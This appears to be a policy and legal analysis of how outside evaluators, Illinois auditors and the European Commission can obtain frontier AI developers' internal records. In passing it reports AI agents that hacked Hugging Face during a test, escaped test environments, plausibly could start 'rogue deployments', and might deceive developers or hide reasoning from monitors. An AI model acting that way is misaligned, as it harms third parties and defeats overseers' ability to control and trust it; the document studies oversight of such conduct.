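At the end of that month, President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading technology companies. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes it as encouraging them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC reported in October that nobody had yet settled how to fund these outsiders, what they could see or who they would report to. A partnership can involve extensive access or very little, so a company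 could honour this wording without disclosing any particular record.

Anthropic was the first of the two to start. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six members, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The highest tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. McCandlish described METR's autumn assessment as separate from this programme, so the assessment does not show how the embedded work is going.

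On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company offers access to saved model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful work. Goodfire will analyse models during training mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

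Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may withhold material from them because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to enforce, since an unfavourable document may well contain intellectual property too.

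The table compares four of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Time | What the evaluators can see | What they cannot see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Began by 15 October 2026 | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams see them | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions |
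| SecureBio at Anthropic | Under way in October 2026 | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a Risk Report | Material beyond that narrow scope | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months; Apollo gave no start date | Relevant code, data, training results and intermediate versions of models | Material outside the agreed claims, models and periods | Apollo publishes its own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence |
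| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Any further material that OpenAI declines to provide | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce publishes nothing on internal-only models |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilots did not meet the September pledge. He noted that OpenAI linked the pilots to the White House accord, a weaker commitment, and did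 not mention Altman's promise.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not already approved. But if one of those employees contacts Apollo's team first, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem that managers have ignored may be unwilling to speak on those terms.

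A dispute at OpenAI in October probably made it harder for outside evaluators to get information from staff. The company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and evaluators who cannot read staff messages depend heavily on what staff are willing to tell them.

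Money can also compromise an evaluator. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from developers, though it uses their models for free. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture's position is much like that of an accounting firm that sells consulting to a company it audits.

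### Whether agreement can replace a legal right

One objection to all these arrangements is that the company under review chooses the reviewer, agrees to the question and decides which further records to release. It can also decline to continue. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

METR's first review of several companies gives this objection some support. In early 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it offered the companies a "silent exit option", presumably a chance to withdraw without publicity. It contested relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered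 little to its assessment. These choices are understandable in a pilot that companies were free to refuse, but readers could learn little from the report about which of the four was the most careless.

Defenders of voluntary access can reply that outsiders have seen more through it than through legal requirements. The same review gave METR non-public information about how the four companies used their models internally. From this information, METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. The Hugging Face investigators then obtained about 1,300 raw transcripts within weeks of an attack. By contrast, the Illinois audits do not start until 2028, and the European Commission made its first requests only a few months ago.

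The reply is correct about what the public has learned so far, but it is too early to make the comparison. Legal access has barely begun, and developers may be granting some voluntary access only because they could later be legally required to give it. OpenAI announced its pilots after months of public alarm, while several state and federal investigations were under way, and nobody knows how much access it would have offered without them.

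Developers are more willing to share some records than others. A developer wants to find out why an agent misbehaved, and outside experts can help, so it may share transcripts and models fairly readily. It has much less to gain from letting outsiders establish that managers ignored a warning. The Hugging Face agreement fit this pattern, covering the agents' reasoning but excluding the company's safeguards and response. Anthropic's arrangement with METR could be an exception, since METR can publish findings on the company's practices without Anthropic's approval.

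Better contracts could reduce the developer's control without removing it. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and open statements about limits on access. An evaluator with those rights could at least report that a company had refused to show it a release memo, but it would still need the company's consent to read the memo.

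## The Illinois audit law and its "reasonably necessary" test

From 2028, an auditor working under the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will have a statutory right to see a developer's records, which METR and Transluce lack. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Until the first audits take place, the main guide to how far the audit duty in section 10(d) reaches is the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed.

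### Who must hire an auditor, and when

Developers that exceed the Act's thresholds for both computing power and revenue must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Because the Act counts the previous year's revenue, a developer that first passed the revenue threshold during 2028 would qualify in January 2029, and the audit requirement would apply from around the start of April.

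The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The developer must publish the results within 30 days of receiving the report, so a developer that is slow to hand over records also delays publication. The first audits may also have little to examine, because the duty to write and follow a safety framework begins on the same day as the audit duty. An auditor hired that January would find almost no history of compliance.

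The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the Act does not define the term. Owning shares would surely count. A joint business group, such as the one Anthropic and Accenture already run, is a less clear case.

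### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10, so the records it can ask for depend on what section 10 requires. The main requirement is a published framework explaining how the developer manages catastrophic risks, which the developer must also implement and comply with. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including risk review before a release, incident response, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

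Section 10 also requires developers to publish a report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments and the results. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The Act requires a broader audit than the check on its framework requirements that the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes. An auditor could check the framework by asking whether the promised tests took place, but also has to check any public statement that a model poses little risk, which requires knowing what those tests found.

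Some duties in the Act fall outside the audit. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state is in section 15, so the auditor has no mandate to check whether the developer met it. But the auditor can examine how the developer identified and dealt with the incident, because the framework covers that.

The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The audit would not normally cover records of a chatbot's conversations with a suicidal user, even if the user died.

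Developers can also influence the audit's scope through how they word their frameworks. A promise that a named committee will see all the test results a week before a release gives the auditor a claim to those results and the committee's papers, while a promise of only "appropriate review" leaves the auditor little to check. The Act requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to all ten subjects but sets no standard of precision, so a cautious lawyer may well recommend the vaguer wording.

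### A narrow and a broad reading

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" to meet its obligations under section 10(d). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* shortens this to the materials necessary to perform the audit. The full wording matters because the obligations include writing a report. In it, the auditor must describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and its rationale, and provide a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure that staff follow its rules.

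A developer that wanted a limited audit could point out that the Act names only unredacted versions of the developer's published documents as audit materials. On this reading, the auditor would compare the public documents with the full ones and look at enough internal paperwork to confirm that the promised procedures exist. The auditor would not need to examine every decision, because the question is whether the developer "substantially" complied. The developer could add that "necessary" is stricter than "relevant", and that if a summary answers the auditor's question, the records behind it are unnecessary.

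The auditor could reply that nobody can assess a control in detail from a description of it. Equifax also had policies for handling incidents, so having a policy does not show that it works. The assessment must cover whether the developer has empowered the senior staff responsible for implementation. An organisation chart can show that a company has a head of safety, but to find out whether she has power, an auditor would have to see what happened when she objected. The law's list of named materials is also expressly non-exhaustive.

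The broad reading fits the text better, because comparing redacted and unredacted documents would not produce a detailed assessment. But this reading mostly lets the auditor look more deeply into the subjects of section 10 and adds few new subjects. The controls in question are most naturally read as those that keep the developer in compliance with that section, so controls over payroll or advertising would remain outside the audit.

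On either reading, "materials" covers documents and data, but the Act gives the auditor no express right to interview staff or run a model. An auditor could argue that a saved model counts as "materials" and that interviews are among the "best practices" the Act requires auditors to follow. A developer could reasonably dispute both claims.

Employees who talk to an auditor also have uncertain protection. Section 20 forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report dangers or violations to the state, a federal authority or particular colleagues, but it does not cover reports to auditors. The Act separately amends Illinois's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the Act in good faith, without restricting who may receive the disclosure. An employee who told an auditor about a violation could probably rely on this amendment. But auditors usually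 need frank answers to their questions, and an employee who gave them without disclosing a violation would have a weaker case.

### Executive messages, transcripts and training code

Suppose a developer releases a model and then has an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. The auditor asks for executives' messages about the release, the raw transcripts of the incident and the model's training code.

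The framework must describe how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards as part of deciding whether to release a model. On the narrow reading of "reasonably necessary", the developer can prove it held a review by supplying the minutes and a signed approval form. On the broad reading, the auditor can compare these with executives' messages, which may show that the executives set the release date before the review began.

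The auditor's request for messages is strongest when something already looks wrong, such as an approval dated after the release. The auditor then has to explain the deviation and its rationale, and the rationale is likely to be in the messages. Without such a sign, the auditor would find it hard to justify demanding six months of executives' correspondence. A request limited to the decision-makers' messages about risk in the two weeks before the decision would be much easier to justify. Some of these messages may be privileged, and the Act has no rule for that case.

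To withhold the transcripts, the developer might first argue that the incident was not serious enough. The Hugging Face attack may not have been a "critical safety incident" as Illinois defines it, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It would then qualify only if a model deceived its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the agents did this. But the auditor doesn't need to win this argument, because the framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

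The developer could then offer its incident report and evidence that staff followed the response procedure. The auditor could not use these to test the report's conclusions about what went wrong, so it would have a good case for seeing at least a sample of the transcripts. The right sample depends on what the developer promised in its framework. If it promised that its monitors would catch an agent leaving its test environment, the auditor also needs transcripts that the monitors did not flag.

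Access to training code is the hardest for an auditor to justify. An auditor may need computing records to confirm which models the Act covers, because computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards its threshold. Those records are separate from the code. Test results and records of settings will show whether a developer kept most of its promises. But if a developer's framework promised never to reward a model for hiding its reasoning from monitors, the code that assigns rewards would be the most direct evidence of whether the developer kept that promise. The auditor could reasonably ask to read that part of the code, but would have no claim to the rest.

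### How a developer may restrict the auditor's work

The developer may impose security protocols on the auditor to protect its trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Among other measures, it can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises, restrict note taking and copying, and forbid the auditor to keep or remove material.

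These protocols govern how the auditor handles a record, and the clause doesn't let a developer withhold it. A developer therefore can't refuse a request for its reward code just by calling the code a trade secret, but it can require the auditor to read the code in a locked room.

Strict enough conditions could still make the audit ineffective. The Hugging Face investigators relied on AI agents to search their transcripts. An auditor with the same transcripts, one screen and no search tools would learn very little. The Act does not require the developer to supply tools or computing power, so the auditor would be wise to settle in the contract who will provide them.

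A complete ban on notes would also be hard to defend. Auditors keep working papers to show how they reached their conclusions, and the Act requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards. It also mentions the auditor's "work papers" and "notes", so its drafters evidently expected auditors to have some.

### What the state and the public receive

The results go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The table shows what they and others can see under the Act.

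| Record | Auditor | The two state bodies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal materials | Whatever is reasonably necessary, under the developer's security protocols | No right to them under the audit clause | Nothing |
| Full audit report | Writes it | No express right to it | Nothing |
| Redacted audit report | Can see it | Receive it within 30 days of the developer receiving the full report | Can read it on the developer's website, with a short summary |
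| Summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Can check them as part of the audit | The emergency agency receives them, normally every three months | Nothing |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Can request them where they bear on section 10 | Receive them within 72 hours | Perhaps anonymised totals, from a yearly report to lawmakers that starts by 2029 |

The Act is inconsistent about whether the state will ever hold the full audit report. Section 10(d) requires the developer to send both bodies a redacted copy and to give them access to a redacted copy on request. Yet section 15(f) exempts any unredacted report "in the possession of" either body from the state's Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The exemption also covers any auditor's working papers that the state obtains. The exemption would be pointless if the state could never have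 these documents.

The exemption may be a precaution in case the state gets the full report by other means. A developer could hand it over voluntarily, or the attorney general could obtain it with an investigative demand or in a lawsuit, since the Act does not limit the state's rights under other laws. The exemption may instead be left over from an earlier draft that gave the state the full report. The drafting is untidy elsewhere. For example, the same list exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30", although the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Either way, the exemption protects the full report only once the state has it, and gives the state no power to obtain it.

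The exemption weakens the case for redacting the state's copy. If the public cannot obtain the full report from the attorney general, the developer can no longer argue that giving it to the state would make its trade secrets public. It could still argue that government computers are easier to break into than its own. That concern is fair where the report describes the developer's security, but it is a poor reason to conceal criticism of its managers.

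A developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character and justification of each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has signed it, so that auditor cannot check the redactions during the same audit. The next year's auditor can check them, because the Act gives auditors the unredacted versions of everything published under it, including the previous audit report.

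### Whether a refusal is punishable

Section 25 lists the violations that can lead to a civil penalty, and refusing an auditor access to a record is not among them. The attorney general would have to show that the refusal amounted to a listed violation.

If a developer refuses access, the most obvious violation to allege is failing to have a third party perform an audit "as required by subsection (d)". That subsection requires access, so the attorney general could argue that an audit without it does not count. This argument would be convincing if the auditor gave up or refused to sign. If the auditor did sign, the developer would reply that it had its audit, and that lawmakers could have written a penalty for each refused document if they had wanted one.

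The attorney general could also challenge the published report. Developers face a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document, and a report is arguably not compliant if missing records kept the auditor from assessing the internal controls in detail. The case would be simpler if the developer's own framework promised full cooperation with auditors, because failing to follow the framework is itself a listed violation. That may discourage developers from making the promise.

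Only a judge could settle these arguments, and only after the attorney general sued. The audit would probably be long over by the time the judge ruled. The Act names no official to decide whether a particular record is reasonably necessary, and it gives no agency a general power to make rules about audits. The penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, and the Act does not provide for an order to hand over the record.

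In practice, the auditor and the developer will have to settle most disputes themselves. They could name someone in their contract to rule on contested records within days. But the Act does not stop a developer from replacing its auditor, so an auditor who insists on seeing too much may not be hired again.

### Other states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Neither law requires an audit of the records behind those documents, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

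An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead puts a new office in the Department of Financial Services in charge. Developers that publish redacted documents must keep the unredacted versions for five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

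The New York office can make rules. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could probably use this power to demand fuller incident reports, but could not easily use it to send an auditor into a developer's files. The California agency responsible for SB 53 has no comparable rule-making power, as Davis Wright Tremaine point out.

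California has since begun to regulate auditors. On 9 September 2026 the governor approved two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must register with the state from 2029. Registration gives an auditor no right to see any record, but a registered auditor's report must describe any "material gaps" in the evidence or access available. The Illinois report need only describe the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, not what was missing.

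Registered auditors in California must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, but an Illinois developer can forbid its auditor to keep material. The two states' frameworks overlap substantially, so a firm auditing a developer for both could face both rules. The conflict may never arise, because California's AB 1405 exempts audits under other statutes that were in operation before it took effect, and the Illinois audit may qualify.

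SB 813 follows a different proposal, in which a state would approve private "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a California agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating them. Developers do not have to hire one, so an organisation would see only what a developer agreed to show it.

An earlier draft gave developers a strong reason to agree. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), in a lawsuit over injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The version that became law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case. The presumption might have persuaded developers to open more of their files. It might equally have led them to seek the least demanding organisation,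 leaving victims to overcome a certificate based on a shallow review.

Virginia considered a similar scheme. As introduced, the bill would have let a state agency license verification organisations (VPAP, *SB384*, 2026). Lawmakers reduced it to a study, which gives nobody access to a developer's records. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether such a framework is feasible. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for the idea, still welcomed the law as the first by any state to advance it.

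These state laws may not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and has called for federal law to override state rules on AI development. The Illinois Act lets developers follow a designated federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own. That condition would not bind Congress, which could override the Illinois audit requirement without replacing it.

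## What the European Commission may demand

The European Commission can demand records directly from a developer, without going through an auditor, and can fine a company that refuses. *Article 88* of the AI Act gives it exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. The Commission explains that the rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

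### Documents that a provider must already have

Articles 53 and 55 require providers to create records before anyone asks for them. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation for each model, including its training and testing process and its evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. An annex lists the minimum contents, such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and the computing power used to train it. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also describe its evaluation methods in detail and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

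Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attack. According to Wilson Sonsini, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission therefore has less to check for older models until then.

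The Act does not specify what a risk assessment should look like. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has to comply with the Act and show how it does so. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

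The table sets out the main records that the safety and security chapter requires.

| Record | Main contents | When the AI Office gets it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | How the company assesses risks, decides which are acceptable and assigns responsibility for them | Within five business days of the company confirming it | A summary, where publication helps to reduce the risks |
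| Model Report | The risk assessment for one model, its test results and safeguards, and the reasons for releasing it | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report | A summary, on the same condition |
| Serious incident report | What happened, which model was involved and how the company responded | Within 2 to 15 days of the company learning of the incident, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Nothing |
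| Supporting documentation | Detailed evaluations, safeguards and the key decisions in the risk assessment | On request; the company keeps it for at least ten years | Nothing |

The AI Office receives the Framework unredacted, and the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires. Companies may remove commercially sensitive material, and details whose publication would weaken their safeguards, only from the public summaries. Illinois state authorities, by contrast, receive an audit report that the developer has redacted.

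A Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples let a reader see whether a test resembles its description, but they are too few to show how often a model cheats.

Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches and finds nobody qualified. They must give the evaluators enough time, information and access for their tests. Depending on the risk, this can include raw chains of thought and versions of the model with few safeguards. The Code does not entitle evaluators to read staff messages or release memos, so even if a company fully complies, its evaluators may not know why managers released the model.

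### When additional information is "necessary"

Article 91(1) lets the European Commission request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing the provider's compliance. In the Commission's text of the article, "necessary" qualifies only the additional information, so the Commission can ask for a model's technical documentation without explaining why it needs it. If it wants a release memo that the company wrote for its own purposes, it must be able to connect the memo to a duty in the Act.

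The phrase "necessary and proportionate" appears in Article 91(3), which covers requests on behalf of the scientific panel, a group of 60 experts that advises the AI Office. The panel must first substantiate its need for the information. The Commission's ordinary requests must also be proportionate, because the EU treaties require this of everything it does. Article 78 adds that authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers. A provider could cite this phrase against a broad request, but the Commission could reply that its powers include requesting whatever Article 91 allows.

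Suppose, as in Illinois, that a company releases a model and an incident like the Hugging Face attack follows. The Commission could easily justify demanding the release memo, since it shows whether the company had assessed and reduced the risks when it decided to release the model. It could also easily justify demanding the agents' transcripts, at least for an incident within the Act's scope, because the provider must document serious incidents and the transcripts are the best evidence of whether it did so accurately. Whether it could justify demanding executives' messages would depend on the wording of the request. Messages about the model's risks in the weeks before release bear on compliance, but most of a year's messages on every subject would not.

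Article 91 lets the Commission demand information only from the model's provider. Anthropic's incidents followed a configuration mistake at Irregular, a company that was helping Anthropic run the tests, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The Commission can ask Anthropic for anything Irregular sent it, but cannot use Article 91 to compel Irregular to answer.

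The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to keep its formal powers for cases where these are not enough, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Earlier in 2026, dialogue was the only tool it had. By May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about a model called Mythos without obtaining access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

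### Testing a model, and inspecting a building

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. In an ordinary compliance case, the Commission therefore has to request records before it can evaluate the model.

The regulation the European Commission adopted in July governs these evaluations. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must specify in a decision which components it wants to access, by what technical means and by when. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

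The Commission may have trouble finding independent experts. When it appoints one, it must consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have some of the people who know frontier models best, all signed agreements with OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. Those agreements give a provider grounds to object to their appointment, though they do not automatically disqualify them.

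The Commission has no express power under these model rules to search a provider's offices or interview its staff. It does have both powers over some AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. Mondaq explains that the AI Office oversees systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and can inspect premises and conduct interviews when it investigates them. An inspector checking a chatbot at a developer's offices would have to keep to the rules on that chatbot, so these powers do not give general access to the model's safety records.

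### Secrecy and the right to reply

Article 91 has no exception for trade secrets, but Article 78 protects them after the Commission has received them. It requires officials and anyone else who applies the Act to keep confidential information, including source code, secret. Authorities must also secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. In its response to the consultation on the draft of the July regulation, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called for better protection of models' integrity and security and for stronger rights of defence.

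Under the final regulation, a provider facing a possible fine may have to justify its confidentiality claims document by document and supply a redacted version with a short description of every deletion. If it misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission keeps the full text, so the redactions only limit what others can read.

Article 94 gives providers the same procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general rules on product safety inspections. An authority must give the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Except in emergencies, it must also hear the company first, allowing at least ten working days (Orrick, 2024). It is unclear whether a request for information counts as a "measure". If it does, a provider could comment on a request before having to answer it, which would normally slow an investigation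 by at least two weeks.

The provider's rights are clearer once the Commission moves towards a fine. The Commission must send preliminary findings, and the provider then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The provider can see the Commission's file only at this stage. Before that, it has to answer requests without knowing what the Commission already holds. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, so a company that leaves an awkward monitoring alert out of its answer cannot be sure that an employee has not already sent it in.

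The Commission normally has five years from a violation to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, not counting time spent in court. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, it can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence so far appears to show a violation (a prima facie finding). For a developer about to release a flagship model, being kept off the market may be a more serious threat than the fine.

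### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but this cannot be right because a Commission spokesman confirmed on 26 August that the requests had gone out (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen published that weekend, quoted in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

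The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. In an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said it had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, concentrating on those that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The Commission sent safety questions to a smaller group, which Virkkunen later put at about ten companies. Some leading developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

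The Commission's safety questions asked how companies protect their models and hardware, including from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access outside evaluators receive, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Virkkunen added in a speech on 9 October that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A company could answer most of these questions by describing its procedures, without handing over any transcripts.

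The Commission asked more specific questions about the summer's incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had each changed their risk assessments since. Both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, and later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin reports, citing Euronews.

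By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent two requests each to OpenAI and Anthropic and received their replies on 24 November. In early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing their replies. The Commission has not fined anyone under these rules, and neither the replies nor the full requests are public.

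Reading the replies will also take time. According to Soares, the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Hugging Face investigators needed AI agents to search the transcripts of a single incident. If an office of this size demanded complete logs from ten developers, it would have far more material to search, which may be one reason why the first requests were mainly for explanations.

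### Whether a "simple request" requires an answer

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, used much the same words to explain why it would not name the recipients. In EU competition law, a "simple request" is one that a company may ignore, and the company risks a fine only if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision to make an answer compulsory. The AI Act makes a similar distinction for some AI systems, and Mondaq's explanation that nobody has to answer a simple request concerns those systems.

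For general-purpose models, by contrast, Article 91(5) states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", with no separate category of voluntary requests. Article 101 allows fines for providers that intentionally or negligently fail to comply. Virkkunen had also told the European Parliament that such requests would "become mandatory" from August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If the August letters relied on Article 91, as Mondaq's account indicates, their recipients had to answer.

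In practice, the Commission may send a second request to a company that does not answer the first. Euractiv describes such a procedure, in which a fine becomes possible after the second request. Article 101 does not require a second request, but sending one would be a sensible precaution if the Commission had called its first request "simple".

EU courts hear challenges only to acts that change a company's legal position, and a simple request for information in a competition case does not. A provider that wanted to contest an Article 91 request immediately could argue that an Article 91 request does, because ignoring it can lead to a fine. The Commission might reply that the provider should wait and challenge the fine. No court has ruled on this, and a provider that waits must either hand over records it believes are protected or refuse and risk a fine of 3% of its turnover.

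### Records of internal testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could both argue that the summer's incidents fall outside the Act. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and the model that did most of the damage was one OpenAI used only internally. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover such testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of the Act's reach.

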